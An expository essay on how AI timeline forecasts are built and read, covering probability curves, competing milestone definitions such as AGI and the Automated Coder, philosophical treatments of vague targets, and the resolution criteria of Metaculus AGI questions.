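# Vague Concepts and Numerical Precision in AI Timeline Forecasts

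## What an AI timeline forecast contains

An AI timeline forecast is a probability distribution over the date when artificial intelligence reaches a stated milestone. The milestone might be a machine that matches human experts at almost every mental task, or the full automation of programming at an AI company. Some forecasters survey AI researchers, some pool public guesses from prediction sites such as Metaculus, and some build mathematical models that extrapolate measured trends.

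*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, reports that the median date on Metaculus for artificial general intelligence moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. The term has no agreed definition, so Metaculus had to write its own test, which sets a lower bar than many common definitions.

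### The vocabulary of dates

If T is the unknown date of the milestone, a forecaster can estimate the probability that T falls on or before any given date t. Those probabilities, plotted against t, form the cumulative curve, F(t) = P(T ≤ t), which starts near zero and never goes down. The mode is the most likely year, when the curve climbs most. The median is the date at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 10th percentile is the date at which it crosses 10%. An 80% interval runs from the 10th percentile to the 90th, which leaves a 10% chance that the milestone comes earlier and a 10% chance that it comes later or not at all.

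The cumulative probability curve need not reach 100%, because the milestone may never happen. If a forecaster gives "never" a 12% chance, the curve flattens out at 88% and the forecast has no 90th percentile. It has no finite average date either, because "never" has no date to include in the average. It still has a median, which is one good reason to quote the median.

In practice, forecasters rarely separate "never" from "very late". The AI Futures Project is a small research group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, gave a 6% chance that artificial general intelligence will still not exist in 2050, a figure that covers both later arrival and no arrival at all.

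### One forecast, read aloud

Kokotajlo also supplies a good specimen of a whole distribution. The philosopher Toby Ord went through it in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay from the spring of 2026. The milestone is an AI "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks". Ord gives the peak, the median and the 80% interval, and also splits the probability by US presidential term. Added up, his figures trace the cumulative curve:

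| Date | Chance that the milestone has happened by then |
|---|---|
| During 2027 | 10% |
| 2028 (the peak) | 27% |
| January 2029 (end of the current presidential term) | 28% |
| 2030 (the median) | 50% |
| January 2033 | 63% |
| January 2037 | 76% |
| Some time after 2050 | 90% |

In this forecast, the most likely single year for the milestone (the mode) is 2028, but the odds are nearly three to one against it arriving by then. The median is 2030, so the milestone is about as likely to come after that year as before. There is a one in ten chance that it comes within about a year and a one in ten chance that it takes more than about 25 years. The mode is earlier than the median because the distribution is skewed to the right, with the earlier dates concentrated in a few years and the later ones spread over decades.

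The forecast is least settled in its late tail. The curve has more than 10% of its probability after 2050, while Kokotajlo gave that period 6% a few months earlier for the looser target of "AGI".

If asked for one number, most people would give the median and say "four years". Ord thinks almost everyone would understand that as something like three to five years. But he puts only 35% of his probability on the presidential term from January 2029 to January 2033, which contains that whole window, so the window itself must have less. Someone who planned for three to five years would therefore be wrong at least about two-thirds of the time. Ord adds that the public tends to treat a named year as a deadline, after which the forecaster has failed.

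Ord prefers to say that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen, that it could be next year or six presidential terms away, and that there is a one in five chance it falls outside even that range. Ord admits that this undersells the distribution, and he is right, because someone with no idea would hardly put 63% on the next seven years. A range with its probability ("80% between 2027 and some time after 2050, and even odds by 2030") takes one more line and loses much less information.

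A forecast also includes the date it was made. By November 2026, Kokotajlo's view had changed sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), including Kokotajlo, gave chances of 35% to 65% that an AI of this kind would arrive before 2028. His spring curve had put that chance somewhere between 10% and 27%. The largest reason for the change was a report in which METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate.

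The November figures also assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead conceded that they had never made clear whether their dates allowed for governments holding AI back, and that they had not all assumed the same thing. They now forecast what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. A reader who expects regulation to slow development would therefore need to shift the dates later.

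### The names of the milestones

Even for one forecaster in one season, the date depends on the event. In the spring of 2026 Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts was 2030, while his median for an Automated Coder, a narrower milestone, was mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). These are the names that come up most often:

| Milestone | Meaning in one line |
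|---|---|
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | AI that can do almost everything a human mind can; no agreed definition |
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers |
| Full automation of labour (FAOL) | Machines can take over every occupation |
| Transformative AI | AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did |
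| Automated Coder (AC) | An AI that its developer would rather keep than its whole human software engineering staff |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | An AI that can do all of AI research and makes human researchers obsolete |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | An AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence (ASI) | An AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks |

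Usage varies more than the table suggests. Kokotajlo and colleagues have mostly stopped using "AGI" as a technical term and now use it to refer loosely to the whole group of concepts. Ord uses "transformative AI" for a system that could take over the world if its aims were bad and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress, which differs from the Industrial Revolution test. Sarma and colleagues give both definitions of HLMI in circulation. One requires machines to outperform humans at every task, while the other requires only that they "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", which is much easier to achieve.

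A small change in a milestone's wording can go with a large change in its forecast date. Sarma and colleagues report that in the 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 2116 for full automation of labor (FAOL), a gap of 69 years between two milestones that many readers would take for the same thing.

Forecasters may also be predicting different stages of AI development. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it is widely deployed, and when it measurably changes society. An AI researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) adds darker events that people also call "timelines", such as the moment after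 which human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

### Four parts of a model

Many of the published curves are based on a quantitative model with four parts. The milestone is the event being forecast. The proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for progress towards the milestone. The trend describes how the proxy grows, and the threshold is the value of the proxy at which the modeller treats the milestone as reached.

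Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead offer an unusually clean case, a model simple enough to work by hand. Their milestone is the Automated Coder. Their proxy is coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1x means no help at all, so the model follows the quantity (uplift − 1), which measures the help alone. Kokotajlo's median estimates are a present uplift of 2x, a doubling time of 5 months for (uplift − 1), and a threshold of 20x. The quantity therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

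months to wait = 5 × log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 21

Counted from the middle of August 2026, that gives about May 2028. Laid out as a chain, with the questions of meaning written beside the arrows, the model looks like this:

```
LOOSE IDEA   "AI that can take over programming"
    |        Which programming, at what cost?
    v
MILESTONE    Automated Coder
    |        What measurable thing stands in for it?
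    v
PROXY        coding uplift, now about 2x
    |        Does the measure keep its meaning over time?
    v
TREND        (uplift - 1) doubles every 5 months
    |        How much is enough?
    v
THRESHOLD    20x
    |
    v
DATE         about May 2028
```

Every step involves a decision that the original idea does not settle. In their 2025 model, Kokotajlo and colleagues define the milestone by requiring the AI to match a full human coding staff working without AI and to use no more than 5% of the company's computing power. A different cap could change whether the same AI meets the milestone.

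The proxy has its own problem, because "speedup" depends on who is measuring. A METR study found a speedup of 1.04x to 1.2x, which METR thought was too low because engineers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. An internal Anthropic survey in April 2026 found an average of 4x. Kokotajlo's 2x is a judgement based on these and other sources.

Estimating the trend then requires at least two measurements of the same thing. Anthropic's two figures were calculated differently. The earlier 1.25x was the median for a group selected for heavy use of the company's coding tool, while the later 4x was a geometric mean. If the two are treated as comparable, they imply a doubling time of about 2 months. Kokotajlo settled on 5 months after correcting for one unusually strong model, and partly because he deferred to colleagues who sensed a slower pace.

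The threshold is 32x in the group's full model. Kokotajlo lowered it to 20x because he thought the full model left out a way in which AIs could get coding done less efficiently than people. Using 32x would make the forecast date three to four months later.

The same arithmetic helps explain why timeline distributions are skewed to the right. If the true doubling time is half of Kokotajlo's estimate, the milestone comes about 11 months sooner, but if it is twice his estimate, about 21 months later. An error of the same proportion therefore shifts the date more when progress is slower than estimated than when it is faster.

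Other proxies besides coding uplift include AI companies' revenue and the time horizon. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

Most forecasters adjust a model's output by judgement before publishing it, and call the result an all-things-considered forecast. Some of the most consequential numbers in a published forecast come from this adjustment, which follows no equation. In December 2025 Eli Lifland's model gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder. He moved it to mid-2032, mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model and shortages of training data, and moved the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. Brendan Halstead, adjusting the August 2026 version, thought its 70% chance by January 2030 was too confident and cut it to 60%.

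### When, what, and which model

People often confuse three kinds of uncertainty when they discuss AI timelines. One is uncertainty about the date, which waiting will resolve. Even if everybody accepted both the uplift model and the definition of the Automated Coder, they would still not know when it will arrive, because nobody knows the present uplift or its doubling time exactly.

Waiting does not resolve uncertainty about what a forecast's terms mean. Ord mentions a February 2026 article in *Nature* which argued that the AI of the time already counted as AGI. He would set the bar somewhat higher, but agrees that the matter is debatable. Settling it does not require another experiment, because the systems can already be examined and the open question is how to use the word "AGI". People disagree about whether this kind of uncertainty makes a forecast useless or only less precise.

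A forecast also contains uncertainty about which model is right. The AI Futures Project's model has 33 parameters. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) presents an alternative with 8, partly because the larger model is so sensitive to one setting. That setting controls whether each doubling of the time horizon comes more easily than the last, and changing it could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Closing that 21-year gap would require evidence about the shape of the time-horizon curve rather than a sharper definition of the Automated Coder.

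Better definitions would remove some of the disagreement among forecasters, but much would remain. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Differences in definition can also make forecasts differ when the forecasters expect the same future. To make "virtually all cognitive tasks" usable, Kokotajlo and colleagues read it as the ability to automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States. Someone who read it as 99% could expect exactly the same events and still draw a later curve.

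## Whether a vague target can have a probability

"Virtually all cognitive tasks" could mean 95% of tasks or 99%, and no experiment on an AI would rule out either reading. Some critics conclude that a forecast about such a target has no content. How far they are right depends on how the target is unclear, and "human-level intelligence" is unclear in at least three ways.

### Ambiguity, vagueness and many-sidedness

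A word is ambiguous if it has several separate meanings, as "AGI" does. Sarma and colleagues collect eight families of definitions. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Other writers use the term for systems that form and pursue complex goals of their own. An AI that did most of the world's paid work but acted only on instruction would meet OpenAI's definition and not the other one. A speaker can easily remove the ambiguity by saying which meaning they intend.

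A word is vague if it has borderline cases, where knowing what the speaker meant does not settle whether the word applies. The standard example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* is a man 1.8 metres tall, who is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall. Measuring him to the millimetre would not settle the question. The philosopher Kit Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, invented a purer case, in which a number is "nice" if it is above 15 and not nice if it is below 13, which leaves 14 undecided. Suppose people agreed that a system is AGI if it can do 99% of remote jobs and is not AGI if it can do less than half. Whether a system that can do 80% of them is AGI would be undecided in the same way.

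Some questions sound vague but have definite answers. We can say where a snake's tail begins, for example, because it starts where the ribs end. "Is this AI as good as a professional programmer?" can also sound like a dispute about words until someone gives both of them the same work and compares the results.

A separate problem is that human-level intelligence is, as the blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) describes it, a "complicated grab bag of abilities". A system can be excellent at some tasks and poor at others, and even exact scores on every task would not show whether it is at human level overall. Sarma and colleagues describe a scale that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues used in 2025 to score AI systems in ten areas of mental ability. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 57% overall, with a serious gap in long-term memory. To judge whether such a system is at human level, someone has to decide how much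 skill in mathematics makes up for a poor memory, and people have not agreed on an answer.

Sarma and colleagues point out that an AI ahead of humans in 80% of areas could be very near AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20%. They also give the obvious solution, which is to define AGI as expert performance at every task. That definition is coherent however uneven an AI's abilities are, but it is severe, because the date of AGI then depends entirely on the task that AI takes longest to master.

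### Sharpenings

A sharpening is an exact definition that someone could reasonably give a vague term. "Tall" might mean over 178 cm, 180 cm or 183 cm. Under Fine's proposal, which philosophers call supervaluation, a vague sentence is true if it is true on every sharpening, false if it is false on every sharpening, and neither if it is true on some and false on others. A pocket calculator is not AGI on any sharpening, while a machine that beat every human expert at everything, including choosing what to work on, would be AGI on all of them.

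Fine's main argument for this scheme applies directly to forecasting. If a blob of colour is on the border between pink and red, "it is pink" and "it is red" are each neither true nor false. But "it is both pink and red" is false, because nobody could draw the line so that the blob fell on both sides. Vague words can therefore stand in strict logical relations. As long as people draw the lines for AGI and superintelligence together, superintelligence will not come before AGI, wherever they draw them. A forecaster who gave superintelligence by 2035 a higher probability than AGI by 2035 would be making a mistake, which one can see without defining either term.

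The scheme also makes sense of talking about "the date" of a vague milestone. If AI eventually meets every sharpening, then each sharpening has a first day on which AI meets it. "There is a day on which AGI arrives" is therefore true, although there is no particular day of which it is true to say "AGI arrives today". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics think this is a little dishonest, since the theorist asserts that a sharp boundary exists and then privately denies it. This is harmless for a forecaster, who can use T for the date without believing that any single moment marks the boundary.

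Rudolf Carnap, a philosopher of science, preferred to replace a loose concept with one exact concept, a process he called explication. De Benedetto (2023) quotes his 1950 definition, the transformation of "an inexact, prescientific concept" into a new exact one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *D. Methodology*, a supplement to its article on Carnap, lists his criteria for the replacement: exactness, similarity to the old concept, fruitfulness and, once those are satisfied, simplicity. The replacement can still differ from ordinary usage, as it did when biologists stopped classing whales as fish because the new class was more useful to them. Carnap also allowed several explications of the same concept for different purposes, and on his view none of them is the correct one.

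Reading "virtually all cognitive tasks" as 95% of remote jobs is an explication in this sense. It is simple and fairly exact, but it is less similar to the original than it looks, since in-person jobs also involve a great deal of thinking. Any high cut-off also makes the date depend on the last few jobs needed to reach it, some of which may stay with humans for legal reasons that have little to do with AI's abilities.

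The philosopher Peter Strawson objected that explication changes the subject instead of solving the original problem. Carnap answered that the problem often came from muddled everyday language and disappears once the language improves. His answer is weaker for timelines than for philosophy. Someone who asks when AI will be able to do their job has a real worry and is only using loose words for it, not confused by them. A precise forecast of something else will not help them much.

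### The objection, premise by premise

Arseny Moskvichev, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, comes close to the critics' position in Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*. AGI is so poorly defined, he says, that there is no "reliable way to identify it". Turned into an argument against forecasts, the thought runs like this:

1. AGI has no sharp boundary.
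2. A probability needs a definite event.
3. So "a 56% chance of AGI by 2035" means nothing.

AGI has no sharp boundary, but many cases can still fall clearly inside or outside the concept. Even the four researchers who argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that AGI already exists conceded that "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary", according to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. They added that people recognise clear cases without exact boundaries, and named humans on one side and the calculator on the other.

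That already makes trouble for the demand for a definite event. Anyone in 1950 who put the chance of AGI by 1951 at almost zero was saying something perfectly meaningful, and right on every reasonable sharpening. Vagueness does no damage to a forecast when the sharpenings agree. When they disagree, the forecaster can give each of them a weight and take the average:

P(T ≤ t) = Σ w_d P(T_d ≤ t)

Here T_d is the date at which AI meets definition d, w_d is the weight on that definition, and the weights add up to 1. Language researchers already treat "tall" similarly. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* describes a model in which the cut-off for "tall" follows a bell curve centred on 180 cm, with a standard deviation of 5 cm. Under this model, a man of 180 cm has a 50% probability of counting as tall, and a man of 185 cm has an 84% probability.

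Suppose a forecaster has three definitions of AGI and, for each one, a bell curve for the date it will be met. The curves have means of 2029, 2032 and 2041, each with a standard deviation of 6 years. The probability of meeting the definition by 2035 is then 84% for the easiest, 69% for the middle one and 16% for the hardest. If the forecaster weights the three definitions equally, the average is 56%.

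The critic can still ask what the weights represent. If the only problem is ambiguity, a weight is the probability that the person asking had that meaning in mind. With vagueness, it is much less clear what a weight would be the probability of. Some philosophers, the epistemicists, think every vague word has an exact boundary that nobody can find. They argue that we should assign probabilities to where it lies. If a man bet, for each birthday, that he would not become old on that day, he would be sure to lose one of the bets, so he should give each birthday some small chance. Their opponents reply that anyone who understands the word "old" knows that there is no such birthday.

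Stephen Schiffer denies that ordinary probability applies to vague claims. If Donald is borderline old and borderline bald, Schiffer thinks we should be as confident that he is both as we are in each claim alone, whereas in ordinary probability the combination is usually less likely than its parts. This view runs into difficulty when a precise claim is added, such as that Donald has an even number of hairs, because our confidence ought to drop. Timeline forecasts always combine a vague part ("AGI") with a precise part ("by 2035"), so a special arithmetic for vague belief would have to work together with ordinary probability. Forecasters can meanwhile give a separate forecast for each precise definition of AGI.

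A forecaster can avoid this dispute by saying what the weights represent. They might be the share of informed people who would use each definition, or the importance of each definition to some decision. If the hardest definition gets 60% of the weight and the others get 20% each, the probability falls from 56% to 40%, even though the forecaster's opinion about AI hasn't changed. The 56% is therefore incomplete without its weights, but that is a less serious fault than being meaningless.

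Some useful figures need no weights. If AI cannot meet a harder definition before an easier one, there is a 16% chance that by 2035 it will be AGI on all three definitions, and an 84% chance that it will be AGI on at least one. The difference, 68%, is the chance that in 2035 AI will count as AGI on some of the definitions but not others. All three events are well defined once the list of definitions is fixed. But people can disagree about which definitions belong on the list, because "reasonable" is also a vague word, and adding one very strict definition could lower the 16% considerably.

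### Hikers in a cloud

In his essay for Forethought, Ord replies to the objection with a story about hikers who see a mountain rising through the clouds. They talk about what it will be like to stand inside a cloud, and then above it. Hours later they notice a faint haze, which thickens until they can see 10 metres, then 9, then 8, and afterwards slowly thins. They can't say when they entered or left the cloud, but they were certainly inside it at some point and above it later. The ideas of being inside and above the cloud also helped them prepare, since they had brought ropes for the poor visibility and cameras for the view. Ord compares AGI to the cloud and superintelligence to the clear air above.

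He concedes that the hikers' concepts were much more useful on the ground, while they planned the route, than in the debatable zones at the edge. He thinks the same is true of AGI, and that we have already entered the debatable zone.

The story is a good answer to anyone who thinks that vague targets are useless, but it works less well for targets with many dimensions. Visibility is one quantity, so everyone on the path can agree that fog is thicker at 8 metres than at 10. An AI can be well past the vague boundary in mathematics and not yet have reached it in memory. Ord copes with this by forecasting transformative AI instead, a later event with bigger consequences. His examples are AI that could take over, a doubled rate of technological progress, and half of all people permanently unemployable. He picks this point because most plans need to produce results before it. In Carnap's terms,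 he chooses fruitfulness over exactness, and the three examples could easily be years apart.

The *Nature* article is an example of judging a borderline case. It was written by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who work in philosophy, computer science and linguistics at the University of California San Diego. According to Erika Johnson, writing for the university, they look for breadth across many fields and depth within them. They do not require perfection or mastery of everything, since individual people lack both and still count as intelligent, nor do they require a humanlike mind. They sort the evidence into three levels, from lowest to highest: ordinary conversation and literacy; expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving in several fields; and revolutionary scientific discovery. They judged that the best models of early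 2026 had passed the first two levels, and that requiring the third would be unfair because hardly any humans reach it.

Critics attacked the definition more than the evidence for the lower levels. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, say the claim depends on redefining a term that originally meant robust, flexible competence in unfamiliar situations. They add that the systems of the time lacked lasting goals and relied heavily on human help. Only this second objection will become outdated as the systems change. On the philosophy site Daily Nous, Daniel Story noticed a shift in the argument. Chen and colleagues start from a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and later dismiss the demand for physical abilities as a bias towards humans.

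Much of this disagreement would remain even if everyone agreed on what the models can do. It also affects forecasts, because any definition on a forecaster's list that AI has already met adds its full weight to the probability for every future date. With three equally weighted definitions, one of them already met, the chance of "AGI by next week" would be at least 33% even if nothing new were expected to happen by then. It would be better for the forecaster to remove that definition from the list and say so.

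### How much of the spread comes from the definition

Ord's concession can be put into numbers. The variance of a forecast, which is the square of its standard deviation, splits into two parts:

total variance = Σ w_d σ_d² + Σ w_d (μ_d − μ)²

Here μ_d and σ_d are the average date and standard deviation under definition d, and μ is the overall average. The first sum is the uncertainty that would remain if everybody agreed on a definition. The second comes from differences between the average dates under each definition.

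The three dates used above, 2029, 2032 and 2041, have an overall average of 2034. They lie 5 years before it, 2 years before it and 7 years after it, so with equal weights the variance between definitions is (25 + 4 + 49) ÷ 3 = 26. A spread of 6 years within each definition adds 6² = 36, for a total of 62. The table also gives the result for a forecaster who knows much less about AI progress and for one who knows much more:

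| Spread within each definition | Variance within | Variance between | Total | Share due to definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 400 | 26 | 426 | 6% |
| 6 years | 36 | 26 | 62 | 42% |
| 1 year | 1 | 26 | 27 | 96% |

When AGI is far off, the vagueness of the term hardly matters compared with everything else the forecaster doesn't know, but when AGI is close, it accounts for nearly all the remaining uncertainty. In the bottom row, the chance of AGI by 2035 is 67%, almost exactly the combined weight of the two easier definitions. At that point the number mostly reflects how the forecaster uses the word "AGI" and gives very little information about the future of AI. The average date is 2034, but AGI is unlikely to arrive that year under any of the definitions.

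The 42% in the middle row is a share of the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. Settling on one definition would cut the standard deviation itself by only about a quarter, from 7.9 years to 6. It would also move the forecast to 2029 or 2041, depending on the definition chosen.

The example assumes that the definitions have equal weights and that the list of them is complete. It gives each the same spread, although the hardest definition would probably have the widest. It also assumes that AI will eventually meet all three, since any chance of "never" would leave no average date. The gaps between the definitions are assumed to stay the same as the forecaster learns more, but they might well shrink if AI that met the easiest definition sped up work towards the hardest. The 2041 definition contributes 49 of the 78 squared years in the sum of squared deviations used to calculate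 the variance between definitions, so a forecaster who dropped it as too strict would get a very different answer.

### Disagreement that definitions do not explain

This arithmetic splits up a single forecaster's uncertainty. Sarma and colleagues conclude that unclear definitions account for "some, but not all" of the disagreement between forecasters. This is a judgement based on the literature, and they don't give a percentage.

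Their figures need some care. They disclose that large language models did the primary drafting of their text, while people directed, checked and revised it. They verified the citations but missed at least one error. In discussing the 69-year gap between HLMI and full automation of labour, they say the survey by Grace and colleagues used the easier of the two HLMI definitions. It used the harder one, which Ord quotes. The error makes the gap look like the distance between a modest target and an extreme one, when both targets were extreme. The survey itself is a safer source for the number.

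The evidence that experts disagree about more than definitions is easier to trust, because it does not depend on an exact figure. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which experts estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. People could still argue about how much human help is allowed, but there is little room to argue about what counts as a solution. One quarter of the experts gave 81% and another quarter only 30%, which presumably means at least 81% and at most 30%. If disagreement about AI were mostly about words, the experts' answers to a question like this should have been much closer together.

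Sarma and colleagues trace much of the remaining disagreement to different views of what general intelligence requires. Some experts expect present methods to reach it with more computing power and data, while others expect that AI will first need new ideas. Two people who disagree about this could accept the same definition of general intelligence and still forecast its arrival decades apart.

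## Turning a concept into an event that can be judged

If two people forecast the same event, they can find out whether they disagree about AI or only about words. Forecasters therefore write resolution criteria, the tests used to decide whether and when the event happened.

Decision analysts check such criteria with a thought experiment called the clairvoyance test, which imagines someone who knows every future fact, including every exam score, company memo and employment figure, but not what the forecaster had in mind. A question passes if this clairvoyant could answer it without asking what it meant. "Will the official US unemployment rate for June 2030 exceed 8%?" passes, though a note may be needed on how to treat later revisions. "Will AI have caused mass unemployment by 2030?" fails, because the clairvoyant would have to ask how much unemployment counts as mass unemployment and how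 large a part AI must have played.

A question can be clear enough to judge and still not be worth asking. "Will a computer beat the world chess champion?" was clear, but once computers played chess well, people decided that playing it was only a search through possible moves. Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* describes a "Great Cycle" in which someone proposes a test that apparently only an intelligent being could pass, a machine passes it, and people conclude that the test never measured intelligence. The opposite fault is just as common. "Will AI be able to do anything a capable adult can do with their mind?" is close to what people mean by AGI, but nobody could list all the tasks, let alone test an AI on them.

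### The two Metaculus questions

Two long-running Metaculus questions favour exact criteria. The weak question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), covers tasks that a typical college-educated person can do easily. The strong question covers tasks that at least some humans can do. The rival site Manifold has a copy of the strong question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which gives the strong question's criteria in full but uses an older wording for the exam.

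| | Weak question | Strong question |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to unmask the machine |
| Knowledge and language | Score 90% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader can tell what a pronoun refers to | Score at least 75% in every subject of a large exam set, and 90% on average |
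| Mathematics or coding | Reach the 75th percentile of students in the SAT mathematics exam, working from images of the pages | Solve 90% of interview-level problems in the APPS coding benchmark at the first attempt |
| Game or manual task | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 from written instructions |
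| Unity | One system does all of it | One system does all of it, and can explain an exam answer or report on its progress with the car |

The unity clause excludes a bundle of specialised programs. The clairvoyant would have the most trouble with this clause, because a language model that sends commands to a separate robot controller could count as one system or two.

For such cases, Metaculus allows the strong question to resolve in three ways. Someone can demonstrate a system that meets every criterion, its developers can make a "confident credible statement" that it would, or a committee of the question's author and two AI experts can decide by majority vote. Any question with a named judge passes the test, however vague its wording, because a clairvoyant can always foresee a vote, but forecasters then have to predict the judges' decision as well as the technology.

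On 26 October 2026, Metaculus gave a median of 3 September 2027 for the weak question, with a range from 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029. For the strong question, it gave a median of 8 November 2030, with a range from 26 March 2028 to October 2036. The percentile table in Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) shows that these ranges run from the 25th percentile to the 75th, so half of the probability lies outside them.

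The lower end of the weak range was already a month in the past. Some forecasters may not have updated their predictions. Others may have thought that a qualifying system already existed and that Metaculus would backdate the answer, since the rules for at least the strong question set the date at the system's first public description.

A year earlier, the median was 17 October 2027 for the weak question and June 2033 for the strong one. Over the year, the strong question's median moved about two and a half years closer, while the weak question's moved six weeks.

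### What AI has already passed

The weak median may have moved so little partly because the remaining obstacles have little to do with general ability. Language models passed the Winograd and SAT tests years ago, although one version of the SAT criterion also requires the training data to contain fewer than ten such exams, which outsiders could not check unless the developer told them. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, wrote in February 2026 that only the Atari game was left, according to Blockchain News.

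That count treats the Turing test as passed, which is debatable because nobody holds the Loebner Prize contest any more. The blog post *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* describes the traditional final, in which four judges each questioned a bot and a human for 25 minutes in each of four rounds. A bot had to fool half the judges to win silver. The organisers dropped the judges in 2019 and then ended the contest. The post calls this test the hardest of the four because it is the only one in which an opponent can probe for weak points.

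A bot in that contest also had to hide abilities that would reveal it as a machine, such as knowing the exact population of Norway. A highly capable AI could therefore fail because nobody had trained it to hide them. When the post appeared, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance that a qualifying system would arrive by July 2024. The post's author found that hard to imagine, and the question was still open more than two years after the July 2024 deadline.

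Leading models can easily handle the strong question's exams and short coding problems, although a poor result in one subject would make them fail the exam criterion. The serious obstacles are the two-hour conversation, the model car and the requirement that one system do everything.

### The letter or the spirit

Critics of the two questions disagree about what the forecasters are predicting. Some suspect that many users see "AGI" in a headline, skip the criteria and give a date for their own idea of it. Others expect users to read the criteria because the site scores their accuracy. If they do, journalists who quote the result as a date for AGI are quoting a date for when a system will meet criteria involving a model car and some exams.

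Forecasts on the weak question are some evidence that people read the criteria carefully. The chatbots of 2026 were surely "weakly general" in the ordinary sense, so people using that sense would have put the date in the past, but most of the probability was still in the future. The strong question's median fits either way of answering. Metaculus could learn more by asking the same people to forecast each criterion separately, because the full set cannot be met before the last criterion is.

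Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gives a 76% chance that whichever system resolves the Metaculus question will fall short of AGI. The market is tiny, and its creator will settle it by whether they feel comfortable calling that system AGI.

Sarma and colleagues argue that exact criteria make forecasts too early, because platforms have to narrow the concept to something easier to achieve. This is plausible for the strong question. But the weak question shows that exact criteria can also make forecasts too late, since a system that fits the concept might not qualify for years, until someone revives a defunct contest or teaches it an old video game.

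### Work, jobs and staff

OpenAI's definition of AGI, based on "most economically valuable work", avoids arbitrary tests. The writer Dean Ball thought that Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's leading model at the end of 2025, was basically AGI or at least met this definition. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra disagreed in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, in January 2026, arguing that the model could not do things like run a vending machine at a profit.

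Even someone who knew exactly what would happen could not have settled that argument, because the definition is ambiguous. "Most" could refer to hours, wages or kinds of task. "Economically valuable" causes a bigger problem, because the price of a task tends to fall once machines do it cheaply. If the definition means work that is valuable at the time, AI could take over one occupation after another and still leave people doing most of the work that employers pay well for. Fixing the list of tasks at a particular year would remove this second problem.

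A standard such as "99% of remote jobs" replaces "most" with a number but needs the same fixed list. It must also specify whether a job counts once an AI could do it or only once employers have handed it over, and at what cost. Sarma and colleagues describe a related milestone as the ability to automate almost all remote cognitive work "given adequate resources", which doesn't specify the cost.

The Automated Coder milestone instead lets an employer weigh the tasks by choosing between the AI and the human engineers. This choice is easy to understand and close to what matters for the speed of AI research, but no company is likely to face it, because a company can keep both the engineers and the AI. To judge whether the milestone had been reached, a clairvoyant would therefore need to know what a company would have chosen if it had to give one up, as well as what will actually happen. A long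 strike by engineers and a long failure of the AI tools would give good evidence, but companies try to avoid both events.

### Cotra's milestones

Writing in Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, Cotra defined near-full automation of AI research as the point at which the leading company could fire all its technical staff and its progress "on relevant benchmarks" would slow by less than 25%. She called the threshold arbitrary and gave a 10% chance of reaching it by the end of 2026.

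In a later issue of Planned Obsolescence, Cotra distinguishes three levels of automation by what would happen if the humans left. At adequacy, work would continue without them, however slowly. At parity, losing the AIs would do more damage than losing the humans. At supremacy, the work would go better without humans, as it already does in chess. Her 25% threshold lies somewhat beyond parity.

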